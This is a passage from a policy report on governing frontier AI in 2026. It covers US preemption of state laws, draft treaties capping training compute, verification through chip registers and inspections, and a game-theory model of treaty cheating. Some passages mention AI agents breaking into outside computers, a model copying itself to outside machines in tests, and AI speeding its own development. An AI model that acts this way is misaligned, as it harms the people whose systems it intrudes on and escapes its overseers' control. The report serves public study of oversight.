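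The president can't preempt US state laws alone, but he can put legal and financial pressure on states that pass them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Six Democratic senators proposed a bill to cancel the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026).

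### Utah's HB 286

The White House has also stopped a bill by writing a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives who once worked at Google, proposed HB 286 for the 2026 session. The bill contained no bans and applied to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with at least $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Employees who exposed dangers would have gained a right to sue.

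A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote.

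The letter had no legal force, but Utah's Republican leaders had reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president. The primary result suggests that Fiefia's voters didn't punish him for having that fight, although many things affect a local election. Fiefia told a panel in December that he had withdrawn the bill and would bring it back in the next session (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

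### Fifty rules or one

Fiefia argues that US states have to act because Congress hasn't, and that they can test different approaches for Congress to copy. He opposes broad preemption, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and loss of control is one of these risks. His argument therefore supports temporary action by US states better than a permanent division of the work.

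Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one national standard. At the same panel, he warned that US states could define AI products differently and impose conflicting requirements. Some online safety laws, for example, require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He said small businesses would suffer most.

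The CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate relies on the CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The small-business argument is also weak for frontier laws, which apply mainly to a few very large companies. California and New York have adopted nearly the same rules, so a developer doesn't yet face fifty different systems. The better reason for a national ban is that a company could escape a US state's ban by moving its training runs out of the state.

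Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed a compromise in which Congress would match the strongest protections that US states have adopted, and courts would deal with any direct conflicts. That would give companies much of the consistency they want without weakening those protections.

### The preemption clause

Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a three-year freeze. Their Great American AI Act, a draft from June 4, would have blocked US state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Fiefia and 202 other lawmakers from 42 US states signed a letter against the freeze, and he later called three years "a lifetime in AI." Washington Examiner's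 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter."

The FRONTIER Act replaced the draft's clause with one that is narrower but has no end date. Section 9(b) of the July text bars US states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce laws that apply to businesses generally, protect children or regulate how people use AI. The text doesn't define "new," so lawyers could dispute whether California's existing law would survive.

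Section 9(b) would have blocked the core of HB 286. It also appears to rule out licensing by US states, because it covers requirements that a developer get approval before training or releasing a model. Yet it might allow an outright ban on self-replicating models, because such a ban requires no disclosure, audit or report. A court could still strike the ban down if it obstructed the federal scheme.

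On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that turns the clause into a minimum standard, so more protective US state laws would survive. A state could then require incident reports within 24 hours instead of the federal 72. She had not published the new wording by the end of November, so the July text is the latest published version.

### The midterms and the veto

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. They take control in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed when the old Congress ends will expire, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

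Even if every Democrat supported a ban, its backers would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Landes doubts that all Democrats would support 20-year prison terms. Trump, who remains president until January 2029, prefers what he calls self-policing. A permanent ban on superintelligence is therefore unlikely to become law before then unless he changes his mind or many Republicans oppose him.

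Congress could attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defense bill. The president could still veto it, but would have to reject the rest of the bill along with the AI rules. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

The FRONTIER Act has better prospects because it has sponsors from both parties and creates a power that officials would use only in emergencies. Preemption may be the main thing Democrats can offer Trump for his signature. His March framework asked Congress to override burdensome US state laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Trahan's new floor makes the bill easier for Democrats to support but gives Trump much less of what he wants. AP reported in December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on preemption, and neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law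 within a year.

Public opinion favors some kind of action, but not necessarily a ban. In a September poll by AP and the research group NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The local ballot measures that passed in November mostly concerned the costs and noise of data centers.

US states may act sooner. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They could pass stricter frontier AI laws in 2027 without Trump's signature, though the Justice Department could challenge them in court.

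## What would a treaty contain, and how far have governments got?

Even a strict American ban wouldn't stop a company from training a model in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore drafted a treaty meant to cover every country.

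The most detailed draft treaty so far comes from staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. Governments have agreed to nothing like this draft. They have signed a human rights treaty on AI, issued a joint appeal and promised to talk, but none of this stops anyone from building a more powerful model.

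### The MIRI draft

Each member country would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the working rules depend on training compute:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer needs permission and inspectors may monitor the run.
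- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without asking.
- For a model that existed before the treaty, further training above 10²³ operations is forbidden.

These limits are strict. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and the California and New York laws apply only above 100 times the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones with that much compute.

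They chose a low limit because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years.

A developer that wanted to train a model between the two main limits would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods from an approved list. The technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ operations.

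Under the treaty, a developer that exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would need to show only the size of the training run and the lack of permission. But a hospital that trained a large, harmless diagnostic model without permission would face the same presumption.

#### Chips and research

The draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and submit a register of them. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips.

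The number 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. They admit that undeclared clusters this small would be hard to find.

Companies could keep their data centers and continue to sell access to existing models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. Factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track each one.

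The most intrusive part of the draft restricts research. It covers better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Teaching or publishing forbidden research would also break the treaty. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would remain legal if it didn't make AI more capable in general.

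Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute would fail without such restrictions. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed for a given performance by an estimated factor of 7.2. That gain equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention could make the 10²⁴ limit far too high.

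In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would probably lead to a fight over free speech. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret even if a private citizen discovers it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. A 1979 case might have settled the question, but the government dropped it.

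#### Who decides, and who is left out

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would run the treaty. Both would have to agree on every new measure, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director could change the limits immediately, but only for 30 days. For example, if a new training method made 10²⁴ operations dangerous, the director could lower the limit at once, but either government could restore the old limit after 30 days.

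An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shared power more widely. Published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by MIRI's leaders, it proposed a council of 15 countries that would decide mostly by majority vote. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have had seats, and the other members would have elected ten more. The later draft gives priority to speed and is based on the premise that the two strongest AI powers won't let others outvote them.

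As a rule, members couldn't sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the treaty. Those countries could still rent monitored chips in member states. Members would have to support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building superintelligence. The draft allows forceful action as a last resort.

Taiwan is a special problem because its company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, while China claims the island as its own. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

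#### Starting and stopping

The treaty could take effect in stages. Governments would first exchange information and build trust, then add limits as political support grew. The chip rules could also begin with the largest sites. In one example, countries would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. A slower start would be easier to carry out, but it would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

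The draft sets no end date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt could last for decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have years of proven success, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Any further development might then take place in one internationally monitored project. Governments could add other conditions, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. These conditions leave a lot to judgment, and a government that benefited from the halt could keep claiming that experts didn't yet agree.

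#### What its drafters doubt

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and use compute only as a stand-in for what a model can do. They accept that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI, hurt the industry, give up America's lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It could also give authoritarian governments new reasons to watch researchers and control computing. They reply that a race could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of a superintelligence, which would be worse for freedom.

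Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that delay makes it harder to design. In August 2025 they thought it was enough to control training, because existing models didn't seem capable of contributing much to building superintelligence. If Amodei is right that AI has since begun to speed up its own development, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use existing models and distinguish a model looking for better training methods from one writing ordinary software. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than controlling training.

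### Two lighter designs

Belfield proposes two institutions that would let frontier AI development continue under supervision. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safeguards and check whether each country's regulators enforce them. It would also promote research and help countries share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation.

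Belfield's agency would grow out of the existing network of AI safety institutes. The institutes would first test frontier models together, then agree on safeguards and monitor compliance, and finally try out inspections of data centers. The chip agreement would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identification number. Belfield thinks the chip trade may be easier to control than the nuclear trade, because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that exporting countries restrict have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. Even so, he expects his institutions to take years or decades to build.

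Belfield and MIRI disagree mainly over whether regulators can recognize a safe training run. If they can, Belfield's plan prevents the worst projects and keeps most of the benefits. Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe. If they are right, a certificate from an agency would be little evidence that a training run is safe.

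Another option is a conditional treaty, which takes effect only when AI crosses an agreed danger threshold. Governments might agree, for example, to stop training larger models once any model can, in a realistic test, copy itself to outside computers and stay there. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has campaigned for one since 2024.

A government that thinks the danger is remote would give up little by signing such a treaty, because it expects never to have to stop. By signing, it would give governments that think the danger is near an advance promise to stop. But the treaty works only if tests detect the dangerous ability in time, and it allows someone to build the first model that has it. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because, once that model exists, governments would have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones.

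| Activity | MIRI draft | Belfield's two institutions | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations | Forbidden | Allowed if national regulators are satisfied | Allowed until a model crosses the threshold |
| Train a model with 10²³ operations | Needs American and Chinese approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Publish a better way to train general-purpose AI | Restricted, and possibly forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
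| Design a faster AI chip | Restricted, and possibly forbidden | Allowed, but the agreement tracks the chips | Allowed |
| Run an existing model | Allowed under monitoring | Allowed | Allowed unless that model has crossed the threshold |
| Import advanced chips without joining | Normally refused | Refused | Depends on the text |

### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have one treaty written specifically for AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It takes effect after five countries ratify it, including at least three of the Council's members. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States isn't bound unless it ratifies the treaty.

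The convention covers AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, each country may apply the convention's duties directly or deal with the risks in some other suitable way. A government could therefore join without applying those duties to its frontier developers.

The exemptions exclude much of what matters for loss of control. The convention doesn't cover national defense, and countries needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that aren't yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. The convention usually wouldn't cover an unreleased model that stayed inside a laboratory, but it might cover one that broke into other people's computers during a test.

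Article 16 comes closest to a red line. It requires each country to consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, but the country may decide that it doesn't. The article covers only how people use AI and doesn't limit how powerful a system they may build.

### The Call for Control

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal at the United Nations. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes three requests:

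1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, including mandatory tests before release and independent evaluation.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

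Reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list at the launch has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so it represents 20 countries and the Commission. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* appears to have counted each name as a country. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The appeal remains open to other leaders, so the total can still change.

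The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), so most frontier developers are based in non-signatory countries. The European Commission's support matters more than most because it can already restrict models on the EU market.

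The Call creates no legal duties and sets no thresholds, and according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Its third request could still lead to something stronger. An institution that brings governments together when a model crosses a threshold would provide part of what a conditional treaty needs, but its members would also have to promise in advance what they would do next.

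The two sponsors haven't settled on a form for the institution. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he is keeping other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN is involved. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre has also compared the institution to the IAEA. He also hopes that the G7 and the G20 will take up the subject. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports exploring a new institution.

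Some critics think a global agreement would come too slowly. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants Europe and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison terms for executives and fines in the billions. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls but said the urgency required practical solutions.

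Spielkamp is right that prosecutors don't need a treaty to act against a company that breaks into computers, and governments can enforce hacking laws while they negotiate one. But those laws apply after a break-in, and they don't limit what a company may train.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days after the Call's launch. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* that the White House announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

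Such a channel could be useful, even though it wouldn't stop a company from training its next model. After Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI took five days to come forward. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank and the company took as long to come forward, the Chinese government might spend those five days wondering whether the US government had attacked it. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

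The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision made with AI and not to let AI carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese news agency Xinhua described Xi's position more generally, saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Both accounts appear in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

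Bessent's version goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which concerned decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it rests on one official's description in an interview. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary promised greater cooperation on AI and that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Even if both armies follow the rule Bessent described, it restricts only how they use AI, not what anyone may build.

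#### Why they refuse limits

Trump's stated reason is America's lead. After the September summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," and that others wanted to stop its progress because it was at least a year ahead of China. He also said he would rather not open American AI to China, so the inspections in the MIRI draft are hard to imagine.

His argument is stronger against a permanent limit than against a short pause. A treaty that held both countries at 10²⁴ operations for decades would erase most of the American lead. But if the lead is a year, American companies could pause for three months and stay ahead even if China did not pause. The lead may be shorter than he claims, and in 2025 MIRI estimated it at about half that.

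China speaks more favorably about control, but it also defends its right to catch up. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported keeping AI under human control and claimed an equal right for every country to develop it. It also opposed technological monopolies and efforts to cut countries off from the AI supply chain. American limits on chip exports are the obvious example. The United States tightened them again days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond.

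Chinese officials could see a treaty that tracks every chip and restricts research on better ones as another form of those export controls. To address this concern, the MIRI draft gives China the same veto as the United States and lets members trade chips with each other. China would still have to stop improving its chips while they were behind America's.

#### Everyone else

An arrangement between two powers would also affect countries that had no part in making it. Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory in Nairobi that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need permission from an American and a Chinese inspector, although Kenya would have no vote on the council. If Kenya refused to join, it could lose access to AI chips.

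Smaller countries have reason to worry about such terms. India has refused for decades to join the NPT because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids all others from acquiring them. The Call's signatories asked for safeguards that don't make access to AI's benefits more unequal between countries. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said governments must keep looking for practical ways to involve more countries.

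Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join once they understand the danger. They would offer these countries security and access to computing, and sanction any that still refuse. The council would start with only the United States and China, because no treaty can work without them, and could add members later. But a government with no say over the rules has less reason to help enforce them, and the draft depends on every country to find hidden chips on its territory.

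### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, and to have the red lines in operation by then, with strong means of enforcing them. As of early December, no such agreement exists. Trump and Xi expect to meet again this month at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could endorse a red line in principle there, but the two or three weeks left in the year would be too short for governments to negotiate a text, ratify it and hire inspectors.

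## Could a treaty be verified, and what would make rival states comply?

A government that limits its own AI developers will want evidence that its rivals are limiting theirs. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering agency, acknowledges that this evidence can't be perfect. She thinks the United States and China could cooperate without trust if each were likely enough to catch the other cheating and the consequences were serious enough.

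### Why the drafts count chips

AI progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power. A researcher can carry an algorithm in her head, and anyone can copy a dataset. But a large training run takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive, fill whole buildings and use a lot of electricity.

The chips also depend on very few suppliers. Besides TSMC, they rely on three makers of fast memory and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip before it shipped.

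Once inspectors know how many chips a country has, they can calculate the most training it could do in a given time. In the earlier example of the Sanders-Casar pause, 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reached 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, also in about 29 days, and 16 chips would take about five years.

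Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips, assuming that each works about two and a half times as fast, which is possible with less precise arithmetic. On either estimate, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would make a forbidden training run very slow.

### How a fixed limit ages

The calculation changes as developers find more efficient training methods. If efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a run that matches today's 10²⁵-operation model gets cheaper quickly:

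| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 29 days | 50 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 days | 17 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3 days | 5.5 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1 day | 1.8 years |

After three years, the MIRI draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would no longer cover this model, though a developer would still need permission to train it. The thresholds in California, New York and the FRONTIER Act have the same problem. By then, a model as capable as today's 10²⁶-operation models would need only 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, far below all three.

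Governments could lower the limit each year. To cover the same capabilities after three years, the draft would have to forbid training above 3.7 × 10²² operations and monitor every H100, because 16 divided by 27 is less than one. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous too, and they doubt anyone could or should monitor those.

A higher limit gives industry more time but becomes outdated in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a hard limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. That thousandfold difference equals about six years of annual tripling.

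A treaty might also slow the tripling, because governments would forbid some of the research behind it and investors would leave. If efficiency improved by only 50% a year, the same model would need about 3 × 10²⁴ operations after three years, so the ban would still cover it. A fixed limit therefore works only as long as governments can hold back research, which is much harder to detect than a data center.

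### Checking what a country declares

Inspectors have to establish whether a country is using its declared chips as it claims and whether it has others that it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks on large-scale computing, meaning the use of thousands of chips for months. Three are technical and three rely on people. The layers are largely independent, so a country that defeats one may be caught by another. The table adds simpler methods from other proposals.

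| Method | What it can reveal | Is it ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and inspection visits | How many declared chips a site holds | Yes |
| Resident inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips | Forbidden work at a declared site | Largely, but it is intrusive and can stop legal work |
| Security features built into chips | What each chip has run | Partly; secure versions need research and perhaps new chips |
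| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared work | Needs research |
| Power sensors, with reruns of declared work | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | Yes, for sites of about 10,000 H100s or more |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Secret projects of any size | Yes, but nobody knows how well they would work |

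Inspection visits are the simplest place to start. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how US officials or approved auditors could check chips sold abroad. The company would submit its records in advance, and the inspectors would compare them with the chips' serial numbers, take photographs marked with the time and place, and report any discrepancy. The visits could be unannounced.

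*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't be continuous. A visit in March gives little evidence of what happens in April. Counting chips also doesn't show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

The technical layers are meant to reveal that difference. Suppose a data center's owner says the site spent a month running an existing model. Inspectors could pick a few hours at random, rerun the work declared for them on a computer both sides trust, and compare the results. Power meters would show how much computing the site did in total. If the declared work accounts for only half of that computing, the owner would have to explain the rest.

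Every step is still vulnerable to deception. A cheat could fabricate work that passes the sample test, and a government may suspect that a rival's chips or sensors contain hidden flaws. In a July 2025 report, Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every problem they identified, but they expected that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers made substantial progress. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cited an assessment that the most demanding forms of auditing weren't yet feasible.

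Until the technology is ready, inspectors could use a cruder method. Countries would gather their chips in a few monitored buildings with resident inspectors and cameras. If the inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control declared chips today, because a chip without power can't train anything. But this method could also shut down harmless services, and companies would resist it.

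The unfinished technology also affects whether governments would accept inspection. The British think tank Chatham House argues that China can't accept rules that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods. Well-designed taps and chip logs could let an inspector check whether a site followed the rules without revealing the weights or methods. That would be much easier for a government to accept than resident inspectors in a server room.

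A treaty based on dangerous capabilities rather than compute would also need inspectors to confirm that a developer really ran its model evaluations, and ran them on the model it actually uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the authenticity of these evaluations among its three goals.

### Finding what a country hides

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden chips are the part of verification most likely to fail. Data centers need cooling equipment, and the equipment becomes less distinctive as they get smaller:

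| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What someone outside could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A site that would be difficult to hide even deliberately |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Very large cooling equipment for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | The kind of cooling found on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

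They rely on a test of software that looks for data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed the four smaller ones. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But 10,000 H100s is more than 600 times the MIRI draft's limit. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could look like a supermarket from above and still break the draft's training limit in a month.

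Sales records can narrow the search. The research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million more are in China with no named owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

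If a tenth of those chips were in one secret facility, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, and hiding 100,000 in one place would be hard. Still, the figures are a good argument for recording chips at the factory as soon as possible, even before governments agree on any limit, because each year of unrecorded sales adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find.

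Inspectors would also need the right to follow up suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the host can't refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that no government has ever used this right. An AI treaty with the same clause might be weaker in practice than on paper, since governments may hesitate to accuse a powerful country without proof.

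### Distributed training, open weights and research

Chip counts work best against one big training run in one big building. Developers may not need to work that way for much longer.

**Distributed training** spreads one training run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a developer could split a run among cloud companies, none of which would see enough computing to raise an alarm unless they shared information. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that training spread over small sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold, but that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections together could restore governments' ability to detect it.

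This seriously weakens satellite monitoring. It weakens a registry that tracks individual chips less, because the developer still has to get the chips from somewhere. The developer also needs people at more sites, any of whom might talk. But a registry that starts with large data centers, as the staged version of the MIRI draft would, leaves this gap open in its early years.

**Open weights** are harder to deal with because the training is already over. The published models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B each took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and nobody can recall the copies. The MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ operations on further training wouldn't help much, because sixteen chips could reach it in about six months and inspectors wouldn't be monitoring a cluster that small.

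A treaty could at most stop developers from publishing the weights of stronger models and require them to guard the weights they keep unpublished. A government has reason to do this before any treaty exists, since it loses the option once a company publishes a dangerous model. But Scher doubts that companies could keep their weights from a well-resourced foreign intelligence service.

Restrictions on research need the most intrusive checks. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

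He lists 28 ways to enforce a research ban anyway. Whistleblowers and spies would look for secret teams. At known AI companies, software would scan code for forbidden work and call in a human inspector only when it found something suspicious. Checking large training runs could be especially useful, because ideas that work in small experiments often fail at full scale. A secret team would eventually want a big cluster, where inspectors could look for undeclared training methods.

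Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for whistleblower rewards. It pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. He would also offer asylum to informants and their families. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is a manageable number to watch.

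AI could undermine this approach by doing the research itself. A secret project would then need chips and the weights of a capable model, but very few people who might later talk to an inspector.

Software that reads researchers' code and messages to verify compliance would also help a government that wanted to suppress critics or steal trade secrets. Scher admits this danger and is uncertain how well countries could verify a research ban.

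### When does cheating pay?

Suppose inspectors could do most of this. Whether a government would still cheat depends on what it expects to gain and lose, which a simple game can illustrate. Two countries each decide whether to restrain their developers or race to superintelligence. The values are invented:

- If both restrain themselves, each gets 50.
- If one races safely alone, it gets 100 and the other gets 0.
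- If both race safely, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50 on average.
- If there is a catastrophe, both get −400, whoever caused it.

Assume that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if anyone races. A country that races alone can then expect 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 400, which is 75. The other results follow in the same way, with country A's payoff first:

| 5 percent risk | B restrains itself | B races |
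|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 50, 50 | −20, 75 |
| A races | 75, −20 | 27.5, 27.5 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 27.5, although both would prefer 50. This is the same trap the AI companies face, except that no government stands above countries to fine them.

A country that breaks the treaty alone gains 25, so to deter cheating, the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed 25. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed 250, or two and a half times the value of winning the race.

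The other country can already punish cheating by starting to race again. A country caught cheating in time would then get a payoff of 27.5 instead of 75. That threat alone can deter cheating only if the chance of detection is above 53 percent. The threat is believable because a country that finds its rival racing does better by joining in than by waiting.

Now raise the risk of catastrophe to 20 percent:

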